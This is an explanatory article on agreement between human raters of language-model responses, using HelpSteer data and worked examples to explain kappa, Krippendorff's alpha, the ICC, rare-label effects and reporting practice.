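# Agreement between human raters of language-model responses, and why it falls for long or off-topic answers

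## What raters are asked to do, and what agreement can show

Developers of language models often evaluate their models' responses by having people, called raters, score a response or compare it with another. Projects commonly give the same response to several raters, who often score it differently. Inter-annotator agreement ("annotator" is an older word for "rater") is the extent to which different raters judge the same response the same way. The evidence that agreement falls for long or off-topic responses is patchy, though the idea is plausible.

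Suppose a user asks whether a sourdough starter with grey liquid on top is still usable. The first 90 words of a roughly 600-word response correctly explain that a starter gives off this liquid when it needs feeding, that the user can pour the liquid away and feed the starter, and that the user should throw it all out if it has pink streaks or fuzzy mould. The rest of the response covers wild yeast, the bakers of the California gold rush and the protein content of six flours, and ends with a recipe for rye bread.

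Three raters score the response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. Rosa gives it a 5 because the opening paragraph answers the question correctly and a reader who wants no more can stop there. Imran gives it a 3 because, although the answer is good, more than four fifths of the text is about something else, and the user has to work out where the answer ends. Beth gives it a 2 because she thinks a response that buries its only safety warning beneath historical background has mostly failed someone standing in a kitchen with the jar open.

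None of them is careless, and each could defend their score using published instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA and includes the guidelines its raters followed. A 5 means that the response is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", which supports Rosa's score, although the same definition also rules out unnecessary information. A 3 means that the response partly helps but misses the user's goal in some way. A 2 means that it mostly fails to capture what the user wanted but is still usable. Raters decide for themselves how much weight to give a correct opening when the rest of the response is long and irrelevant.

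### Scores, comparisons and marks in the text

Rosa, Imran and Beth each gave a Likert rating, a score on a short ordered scale. Raters can give one score for the whole response or one for each of several qualities. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset above, had at least three people score every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two more raters joined when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, as they would have with Rosa and Beth.

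Separate scores should reduce disagreement, provided that raters know which quality a given fault belongs to. This is not obvious for irrelevant material. The HelpSteer2 guidelines list "contains irrelevant information" as a fault of correctness, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines list it as a fault of coherence, so the sourdough response would lose points on a different quality in each project. Both projects also rate length on its own scale. HelpSteer3 raters should normally ignore length when they choose between two responses, except to break a tie, but irrelevant extra words count against coherence.

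A pairwise preference is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. HelpSteer3 raters choose among six options, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", or declare neither response valid. LMArena, a public website where people write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models, also accepts a tie. Raters comparing responses don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but they still have to weigh different qualities against each other. For example, the sourdough response is more complete than a 40-word reply that gives the right advice but omits the warning about mould, while the shorter reply is more to the point. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) say such choices are hard and noisy partly because one response is rarely better than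 another in every respect. Their raters needed about seven minutes to compare a pair of long responses.

Raters can also highlight passages in a response and record what is wrong with them. CH-Wang and colleagues had people highlight whatever they liked or disliked and pick reasons from a checklist. On average, the raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones, and the marking added just 36 seconds to comparing a pair. Unlike a single score, marks on the sourdough response might show that all three raters agree on which paragraphs stray and differ only over how much the straying matters.

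Agreement on marks is hard to interpret because an unmarked passage is ambiguous. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on the exact passages marked, but they had not told raters to mark every fault, so a rater who left a sentence unmarked might well have agreed with another rater's complaint about it. Translation researchers, who have long used error marking, also find low overlap. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between rounds of human marking reached at most 0.51 on the F1 measure, where 1 means identical marks and 0 means none in common.

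### Agreement in place of a correct answer

If a prompt asks for 17 times 23, a script can compare the response with 391. A gold standard is a set of answers or scores that people accept as correct and can check others against. Parts of the sourdough response can be checked this way, since whether pink streaks signal spoilage is a matter of fact. But there is no gold standard for the helpfulness of the entire response. Wang and colleagues make the same point in HelpSteer3 about a request for an engaging story. Its creativity, pace and plot matter to readers, but no one can easily verify them.

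*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), a handbook chapter on labeling language data, explains why researchers measure agreement when they cannot check labels directly. The guidelines are supposed to define a correct label for every item, but the raters produce the labels, so the researcher has no independent answers to compare them with. The researcher can still test whether different people following the same guidelines produce the same labels. If they don't, there is no reason to expect the labels to be correct. Artstein calls agreement "necessary but not sufficient" because labels that raters agree on may still be wrong.

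For agreement to be evidence that other people could label the material the same way, raters must follow written guidelines and work alone, they must come from a population the researcher can describe, and the sample they label must resemble the rest of the material. Two raters who discuss the hard cases will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that a third person could apply the guidelines the same way.

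Artstein's argument assumes that a correct label exists, which is open to doubt for the quality of open-ended text. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ratings in software engineering, argues that there may be no single correct rating for criteria such as the conciseness of a code summary. It uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating the median or mean of conflicting human scores as the one right answer. If this is correct, low agreement may mean either that the rating process was sloppy or that careful people value the response differently. An agreement figure cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can a single score. A tired rater who stopped reading after the opening paragraph would have given the sourdough response the same 5 as Rosa.

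### When every rater agrees and every rater is wrong

Raters can agree completely and still be wrong if they share a false belief. For example, five raters who grew up believing that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China might all give the top mark for correctness to a response that says so fluently and in convincing detail. Adding fifty more raters with the same belief would not reveal the error.

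Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads five pounds too heavy is reliable but misstates everyone's weight, so high reliability does not guarantee validity. A scale whose readings jump about is unreliable, and this limits its validity because no single reading deserves much trust.

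The blog also describes a case from Google's own work, in which people decided whether advertisements broke company policy. One group of non-specialists used the existing labeling tools, another used new ones, and analysts compared both groups with experts. The group with the old tools agreed among themselves more than the experts did, but they flagged too many advertisements. The group with the new tools agreed among themselves less than the old-tool group, yet their pooled judgments were closer to the experts'. An analyst who looked only at agreement would have kept the worse tools. This conclusion relies on the experts as the standard, and the blog acknowledges that experts also err and disagree.

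Project rules can guard against some mistakes that raters share. Wang and colleagues encouraged the HelpSteer3 raters to search the internet when checking facts. A search would probably have corrected the Great Wall panel's mistake, but it helps less when raters share a taste, such as a liking for confident prose.

### Four parts of a score

A simple model makes it easier to say what raters are disagreeing about:

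*score = quality of the response + the rater's habitual severity + how this rater reacts to this response + momentary error*

Severity is how strict or generous a person is across everything they rate. The reaction is specific to one rater and one response: Beth may be no harsher than her colleagues in general and still dislike digressions in advice about food safety. Momentary error covers whatever would come out differently if the same person rated the same response on another day, such as fatigue or a misread line. With invented numbers, the three sourdough scores might break down like this:

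| | Rosa | Imran | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Habitual severity | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reaction to this response | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Momentary error | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Score | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Many other breakdowns would produce the same 5, 3 and 2, so three scores on one response are not enough to tell which is right. To estimate severity, a researcher needs each rater's scores on many responses. To separate a lasting reaction from momentary error, the same person needs to rate the same response again. Few projects collect repeat ratings, partly because, as Artstein notes, people may remember what they said the first time. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same problem with automatic raters. Its design yields only one observation for each combination of conditions, so the most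 specific interaction cannot be separated from leftover error.

Simpler versions of the model leave out a rater's reaction to a particular item. The version on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog includes only an item's true value, a labeler's bias and random noise, so it assumes that a person who finds one joke funnier than others do will find all jokes funnier by about the same amount. *Rating the Raters* (2026) relaxes this assumption by adding a term for each pairing of rater and rating question, which adjusts the rater's severity for that question alone. It finds that language models were more lenient than their overall severity predicted when deciding whether a text was hate speech.

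Correlation can miss large differences in severity between raters, because it reflects how they order the responses and doesn't change when all of one rater's scores shift by the same amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most generous model averaged 30 points above the human reference and the strictest averaged 189 points below it, but all the models correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

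Scores also vary substantially for reasons other than rater severity. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model to 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which eight people had scored from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model estimates each summary's quality, each rater's severity and how hard it is to earn a high score on each dimension, then uses these estimates to predict every individual score. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points, nearly a full step on the scale. That error partly reflects raters' reactions and momentary mistakes. It also reflects real differences within a summary, because the model allows each summary only one level of quality, even if the summary reads smoothly but gets its facts wrong.

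Averaging many raters removes some of these parts. Momentary errors tend to cancel, as do personal reactions, such as when one rater dislikes digressions and another doesn't mind them. Differences in severity also cancel if the raters are fairly sampled from a larger pool. The average still reflects the quality of the response, along with anything the pool has in common. If every rater is lenient, the average is too high, and if every rater believes the Great Wall is visible from space, the average reflects that mistake. Analysts who use generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing up the variation in scores, make a similar distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the method separates effects that shift all scores from effects that reorder responses, and that showing the scores capture the intended quality takes additional evidence.

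How a project assigns its raters also matters. When the same people score every response, their average severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with an average of 3.4 per response, so three strict raters could score one response and three generous raters the next. Wang and colleagues had each rater score both responses to a prompt in sequence, which helps because the rater's strictness then affects both scores equally. Pairwise preferences also cancel out a rater's severity, but they still reflect a dislike of digressions when only one of the two responses digresses.

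### What depends on the scores

Developers use these judgments first to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score a response. They then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted scores. HelpSteer2 concluded from early trials that agreement was crucial for this training, since noisy scores can make it harder for a model to learn which responses deserve high scores. Its dataset keeps the three most consistent ratings of each response and excludes responses whose helpfulness scores still differ by more than two points. The sourdough response would either have lost its outlying score or been discarded, so the reward model would have learned little from the disagreement.

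Arena, formerly called LMArena, uses its visitors' votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. The company says these votes have already affected how developers train models and which ones they release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 people had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

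Researchers also use human scores to evaluate automatic judges, which are language models that score other models' responses in place of people. They usually pool the human scores for each item and measure how closely the judge matches the result. He et al. point out that this favors the judge, because pooling removes much of the individual raters' noise, while the human agreement figure beside it comes from comparing individual raters with each other. When they reran the comparison on three software-engineering datasets, measuring each human against the pooled scores of the remaining humans, the best judges from the original studies fell below the human level overall. In one dataset, six people rated 400 descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4. Their highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points on 45 to 50 percent of the descriptions, depending on the quality being rated.

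## How agreement is calculated, and what each statistic misses

Researchers can summarize agreement in many ways. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a 1988 comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. The choice matters because the same scores can look like perfect agreement on one measure and worse than chance on another. For example, two raters might score the helpfulness of ten responses from 1 to 5 as follows:

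| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Rater B always gives one point less than rater A, so they agree exactly on how the responses compare but never give the same score. The next table lists the common statistics, the data each one suits and its value for these ten responses.

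| Statistic | Data it suits | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels, two raters | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels, two raters | −0.27 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scores, two raters | 0.68 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered labels, two or more raters, equal number of ratings per response | −0.31 |
| Randolph's kappa | As for Fleiss's kappa, when raters are free to use each label as often as they like | −0.25 |
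| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, any number of raters, missing ratings allowed | −0.24 for unordered labels, 0.63 for numerical scores |
| Pearson correlation | Numerical scores, two raters | 1.00 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Ordered scores, two raters | 1.00 |
| Single-rater ICC | Numerical scores, two or more raters | 0.65, 0.70 or 1.00, depending on the version |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

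Percent agreement is the share of responses to which both raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but on a five-point scale it counts a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. Some studies therefore report the share of scores that fall within one point of each other as well.

Raters can also agree by chance, and how often they do depends on the number of labels and how often each is used. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two people who pick labels at random will agree half the time if there are two labels and a third of the time if there are three. They will agree more often if both use one label much more than the others. An agreement of 70 percent can therefore be good in one study and poor in another.

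Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if each rater used each label as often as they actually did but ignored the response. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

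Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people label 100 utterances as either statements or requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so p_o is 0.70. One person labels 30 percent of the utterances as statements, and the other labels 40 percent that way. By chance, both would choose "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the time. These add up to a p_e of 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

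For raters A and B, the same steps start from a p_o of 0. Rater A gives a 2 to 20 percent of the responses, a 3 to 30 percent and a 4 to 30 percent. Rater B gives those scores to 30, 30 and 20 percent. Rater A never gives a 1 and rater B never gives a 5, so those scores cannot match. Chance agreement is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, and kappa is (0 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or −0.27. Plain kappa suits labels with no order, such as "refusal", "factual error" and "off-topic", so it is a poor fit for these ordered scores.

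Kappa can also be higher when one rater is consistently more severe than the other. Suppose two raters agree that 40 of 100 responses are helpful and 20 are unhelpful, but disagree about the other 40. If each rater is the more generous one in half of the disagreements, kappa is 0.17. If rater A is the more generous one every time, kappa rises to 0.29, even though no more labels match, because raters with different habits would match less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious fault. Scott's pi, an older statistic, avoids it by using both raters' pooled labels to calculate chance agreement, and is 0.17 in both cases. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than kappa, and that the two are equal when both raters give each label the same number of times.

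### Partial credit for near misses

Weighted kappa suits ordered scores because it counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)*

Quadratic weights, the most common choice for Likert ratings, square the distance between the two scores, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a four-point difference as 16. Raters A and B always differ by one point, so their average squared difference is 1. Pairing their scores at random would give an average of 3.1, which is the sum of the variance of A's scores (1.05), the variance of B's (1.05) and the squared difference between their averages (1). Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.1, or 0.68.

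Linear weights use the plain distance, so a four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference, rather than sixteen times. The average distance expected by chance is then 1.4, and weighted kappa falls to 1 − 1/1.4, or 0.29. A "weighted kappa" reported without naming the weights could be either figure.

### More than two raters, and missing ratings

When three people rate a response, two may agree while the third does not, so percent agreement needs a new definition. Fleiss's kappa uses the share of rater pairs that match. Rosa, Imran and Beth gave the sourdough response a 5, a 3 and a 2, so none of their three pairs match. If Imran had also given a 5, one pair in three would have matched. Fleiss's kappa averages this share over all responses, calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all the raters, and puts both figures into the kappa formula. Despite its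 name, it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, which is why it gives −0.31 for raters A and B while Cohen's kappa gives −0.27.

Randolph's kappa also uses matching pairs but sets chance agreement at 1/k, where k is the number of available labels. With five possible scores, chance agreement is 0.20 however often the raters use each score. Raters A and B therefore get (0 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or −0.25. For two raters, it equals S, a statistic from 1954. The main limitation of Randolph's kappa, according to James's guide to choosing agreement statistics, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), is that it assumes all labels are equally likely. Another weakness is that a project can raise the figure by adding labels that nobody uses. Agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of 0.80 with two labels but 0.875 with five, even if the raters ignore the extra three.

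Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

To calculate alpha, an analyst averages the distances between scores that different raters gave to the same response, divides this by the average distance between all pairs of scores in the dataset, and subtracts the result from 1. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, and for ordered scores it depends on how many ratings lie between the two. Raters A and B have an average squared difference of 1 on the same response and 2.74 across all pairs of their 20 scores, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.74, or 0.63.

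Alpha can use all available pairs of ratings, so responses may have different numbers of ratings, and it excludes only those with a single rating. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents it as suitable wherever two or more ways of producing data apply to the same items, and Hayes and Krippendorff recommend it as the standard measure. In their example, five people read 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rated how the articles portrayed the challenger, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). The readers produced 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when the analysis treated the ratings as ordered and 0.48 when it treated them as unordered labels, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

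Alpha is closely related to the kappas. When two raters use unordered labels and no ratings are missing, it approaches Scott's pi as the number of ratings grows, because both statistics pool the raters' labels. Hayes and Krippendorff correctly match alpha with pi, whereas James equates it with Cohen's kappa.

### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, measure only whether the raters put the responses in the same order. Both kinds are 1.00 for raters A and B. These values are useful for a project that only ranks responses both raters scored, but would be misleading for one that discards every response with a score below 3, because rater A's scores would remove two of the ten responses and rater B's would remove five.

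The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability directly. The single-rater ICC describes how far a project can rely on one score from one person. One common version, ICC(2,1), treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool:

*ICC(2,1) = response variance / (response variance + severity variance + leftover variance)*

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The leftover variance combines raters' reactions to particular responses with momentary error. For raters A and B, the estimated response variance is 1.17. Severity variance is 0.50 because their average scores differ by one point, and the leftover variance is zero. The ICC is therefore 1.17/1.67, or 0.70.

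ICC(3,1) ignores differences in severity and measures only whether the raters are consistent with each other, so it gives 1.00. ICC(1,1) gives 0.65. It is for projects in which different people rate each response, so severity can't be separated from other error. HelpSteer2 is closest to this design. Versions ending in *k* instead of 1 give the reliability of the average of several raters, which is normally higher than a single-rater figure and not comparable with it.

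### When one label is rare

Chance correction can produce surprising results when raters use one label for nearly everything. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 responses is off-topic, and they agree on 90 of them. Kappa depends heavily on which 90:

| | Labels equally common | Off-topic label rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say on-topic | 45 | 90 |
| Both say off-topic | 45 | 0 |
| Only rater A says off-topic | 5 | 5 |
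| Only rater B says off-topic | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each rater says "on-topic" 95 percent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 90.5 percent of the responses, both saying "on-topic" for 90.25 percent and "off-topic" for 0.25 percent. The raters' 90 percent agreement is slightly lower than this chance level.

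Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox. Whether the low figure is misleading depends on what the labels are for, though many papers treat it as a flaw in the statistic. In the right-hand column, the raters called ten responses off-topic between them but never agreed on one. They have shown no shared ability to find off-topic responses, so a kappa near zero is a reasonable summary if that is what the labels are for. The 90 percent agreement may still be good enough for confirming that a model usually stays on topic.

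The stronger complaint is that kappa becomes unstable because it depends on very few responses. If each rater had also called off-topic one of the responses that only the other had, settling two of the ten disputes, raw agreement would have risen only from 90 to 92 percent, but kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.29.

*Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025) shows why it helps to check whether rare labels explain a low kappa. In the study, language models assembled stories, called Frankentexts, mostly from passages copied from human-written books. Three freelance raters read 30 of the stories, each around 500 words long. For each story, they answered yes or no on relevance to the prompt and on coherence, and judged whether a person or an AI had written it.

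| Judgment | Split between the two labels | Majority agreement | Matching pairs of raters | Matching pairs expected by chance | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92% / 8% | 92.2% | 84% | 84% | 0.040 |
| Coherence | 71% / 29% | 83.3% | 67% | 59% | 0.189 |
| Human or AI author | 61% / 39% | 74.4% | 49% | 52% | −0.075 |

The paper reports the label splits, majority agreement and kappa, and the two columns of matching pairs are calculated from those figures. Majority agreement here is the share of individual labels that match the majority label for the same story. With three raters and two labels, at least two raters always agree, so this figure cannot fall below 67 percent. A result of 74.4 percent is less than 8 points above that minimum, so it is much less impressive than it looks.

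Pham and colleagues attribute the low kappas to skewed labels. That explains the result for relevance, where the raters said yes so often that they would have matched about 84 percent of the time by chance. For authorship, though, neither label was rare, and pairs of raters matched slightly less often than chance would predict. The raters did not agree on which stories seemed AI-written. Coherence falls in between, with a little agreement beyond chance.

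The same project obtained much higher figures in a separate task, in which three raters read 20 pairs of stories and gave ratings from 1 to 7. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.52 for creativity to 0.81 for language use. The task, the scale and the statistic all changed, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be even larger. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6 percent of labels, but Cohen's kappa was 0.067 because "correct" was by far the most common label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the automatic extraction of legal reasoning, ratings of how well summaries were written matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and were never more than one point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11. Partial credit for near misses could not help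 because nearly all the scores were the same and the calculation of chance agreement gives the same credit.

One common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports alongside ordinary kappa. For two labels it equals 2 × p_o − 1, the same as Randolph's kappa, so it is 0.80 in both columns of the off-topic example. This makes it stable, but it does not show that the raters in the right-hand column never agreed that a response was off-topic. Gwet's AC1, which James recommends considering when labels are very unbalanced, is even higher in that column, at about 0.89.

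No single number can show both facts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of automatic judges, therefore reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges, and raw agreement. Separate figures for each label also help. In the left-hand column of the off-topic example, the raters agreed on 45 of the 55 responses that at least one of them called off-topic, compared with 0 of 10 in the right-hand column.

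### When the responses are all about equally good

Numerical scores have a similar problem when the responses in a sample differ little in quality. If severity, personal reactions and momentary error are combined into a single rater variance, reliability for one rater is:

*reliability = response variance / (response variance + rater variance)*

Suppose a project collects responses from both weak and strong models, with a response variance of 1 and a rater variance of 0.5. Reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The same raters then score responses from strong models only. These are closer in quality, with a response variance of 0.25, and the rater variance stays at 0.5. Reliability falls to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

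The difference between two people's scores for the same response has a standard deviation of one point in both samples, so the raters are equally noisy. But the real differences between responses are now smaller. Statisticians call this restricted range, and it lowers correlations and quadratic weighted kappa as well as the ICC.

Rare yes-or-no labels can lower kappa for the same reason that a narrow range of ratings can lower the ICC, because there is little variance between responses. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous to the ICC. If half the responses are off-topic, the variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.25, but if only 5 percent are, it is less than 0.05. In *From Judgments to Issues*, the counts of reasons given for citations were well spread out, unlike the ratings of summaries, and the counts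 had a linear weighted kappa of 0.91.

The ICC can be lower for long responses even if raters find them no harder to judge. If only the strongest models in a sample write long responses, those responses may all be fairly good, and the lack of variation between them lowers the ICC. The ICC can also stay the same when raters become noisier. If response variance and rater variance both double, an ICC of 0.67 stays at 0.67.

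To tell these cases apart, a study needs to report the response variance and the rater variance separately for short and long responses. A reliability of 0.33 could come from a response variance of 0.25 and a rater variance of 0.5, as above, or from a response variance of 1 and a rater variance of 2, which would mean the raters were much noisier.

### How high is high enough

Many papers describe their results with labels from Landis and Koch:

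| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 33 of 69 from New Orleans. Cohen's kappa was 0.21 and 0.30 respectively, and both values count as fair. One more disagreement about a Winnipeg patient would have lowered kappa to about 0.20, which counts as slight.

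Researchers who follow Krippendorff's stricter cut-offs rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 figure to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, the systematic labeling of texts and other media. He observed that correlations between two hand-labeled variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.80. This is a practical observation about one use of labels, and there is no obvious reason for the same number to apply to training a reward model.

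Reidsma and Carletta tested the cut-off for machine learning with a simulation, in which they knew the correct labels. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, added errors to imitate human raters, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the other 1,000 against both the faulty and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network learned well even from labels with a low kappa, because the errors had no pattern for it to copy. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the faulty ones.

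When the simulated raters instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same error, so the network's measured accuracy was too high. This happened at kappas below about 0.55 when the input strongly predicted the correct label, but it could happen even at kappas above 0.80 when the input was only a weak guide. Kappa alone was therefore not enough to judge whether the data were usable. Raters of model responses would introduce this kind of error if they habitually marked down every long answer.

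The cut-offs are also the same whichever statistic a study uses, so the ten scores from raters A and B are "poor" by plain kappa, "fair" by linear weighted kappa and "substantial" by quadratic weighted kappa. James adds that psychologists and medical researchers often look for an ICC above 0.75, and that some researchers reject fixed thresholds for subjective tasks, preferring to repeat the rating process and compare the results. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on what people will do with the ratings. A project that removes individual responses based on one person's rating needs higher agreement than one that compares the average scores of two models over thousands of responses.

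### What a study should report

To interpret an agreement statistic, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what training and guidelines they had, whether they worked alone, how many people rated each response, and whether the same people rated all of them. Pay and deadlines also matter. James warns that time pressure encourages superficial judgments, which may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

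Papers should name the statistic in full, giving the weights for weighted kappa, the distance measure for alpha, and, for ICC, the version and whether it describes one rater or an average. Beside any chance-corrected figure, they should report raw agreement and the number of times raters used each label, so that readers can recognize rare labels. For numerical scores, they should instead report the response variance and the rater variance. A review of 591 language datasets, cited by James, found that many papers reported kappa-type figures without considering label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise.

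Every agreement figure is an estimate from a sample, so it also needs a confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing data and recalculating alpha for each. For the 40 newspaper articles, they drew 10,000 samples of 239 pairs of ratings. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true value was below a threshold of 0.70 was about 1 percent, compared with about 95 percent for a threshold of 0.80.

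Finally, a study should describe the form of the disagreement and, where privacy allows, publish each rater's individual scores. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking at only the items on which two raters disagree, and testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern, but a pattern may exist even if they don't, especially in a small sample. For raters A and B, the pattern is visible in the scores themselves. A useful report would give the exact agreement (0 percent), the quadratic weighted kappa (0.68) and the correlation (1.00), and add that rater B scored every response exactly one point lower.

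## How much raters agree on model responses

In several datasets of open-ended responses, raters reached a weighted kappa or an alpha of between 0.4 and 0.5 for overall quality before anyone removed disagreements. Published figures of 0.7 to 0.9 often describe the ratings left after that removal. Agreement was already in the lower range in MT-Bench, a 2023 collection of votes between pairs of chatbot conversations. Human raters matched the majority vote 82.7 percent of the time, but in *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated an alpha of only 0.478 for the same votes.

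### Clearer instructions and filtering in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues published rater agreement at three stages of HelpSteer2, which shows how a project can move from the lower range to the higher one. They used quadratic weighted kappa for pairs of raters because, with about 1,000 raters, the same few people rarely rated the same responses.

| Quality | First ratings | After changes to the process | After removing disputed prompts |
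|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Clearer guidelines explain only part of the rise between the first two columns. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, settled some hard cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether coherence includes fit with earlier turns of the conversation. But they also put every rating through at least two human reviews, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per response, and deleted the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Deleting ratings this way raises agreement without changing how people rate.

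The sourdough response, scored 5, 3 and 2, shows how much selecting scores can raise measured agreement. If the two extra raters required by HelpSteer2's rules gave it a 5 and a 4, the project would keep 5, 5 and 4 and drop Imran's and Beth's scores. The average squared difference between raters, which is used to calculate quadratic weighted kappa, would fall from 4.67 to 0.67 even though no rater changed a score.

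The changes in the last column come only from filtering. Wang and colleagues dropped prompts whose helpfulness scores were still too far apart, which removed about 10 percent of the data. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness (0.94). It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. This pattern is expected because the filter used only helpfulness scores.

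The middle stage had a broader effect, raising agreement on verbosity by 0.19 and on complexity by 0.12. Selecting for agreement on helpfulness is unlikely to explain all of that, so clearer guidelines, the removal of unreliable raters or both probably helped. The published figures don't show which of these helped. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

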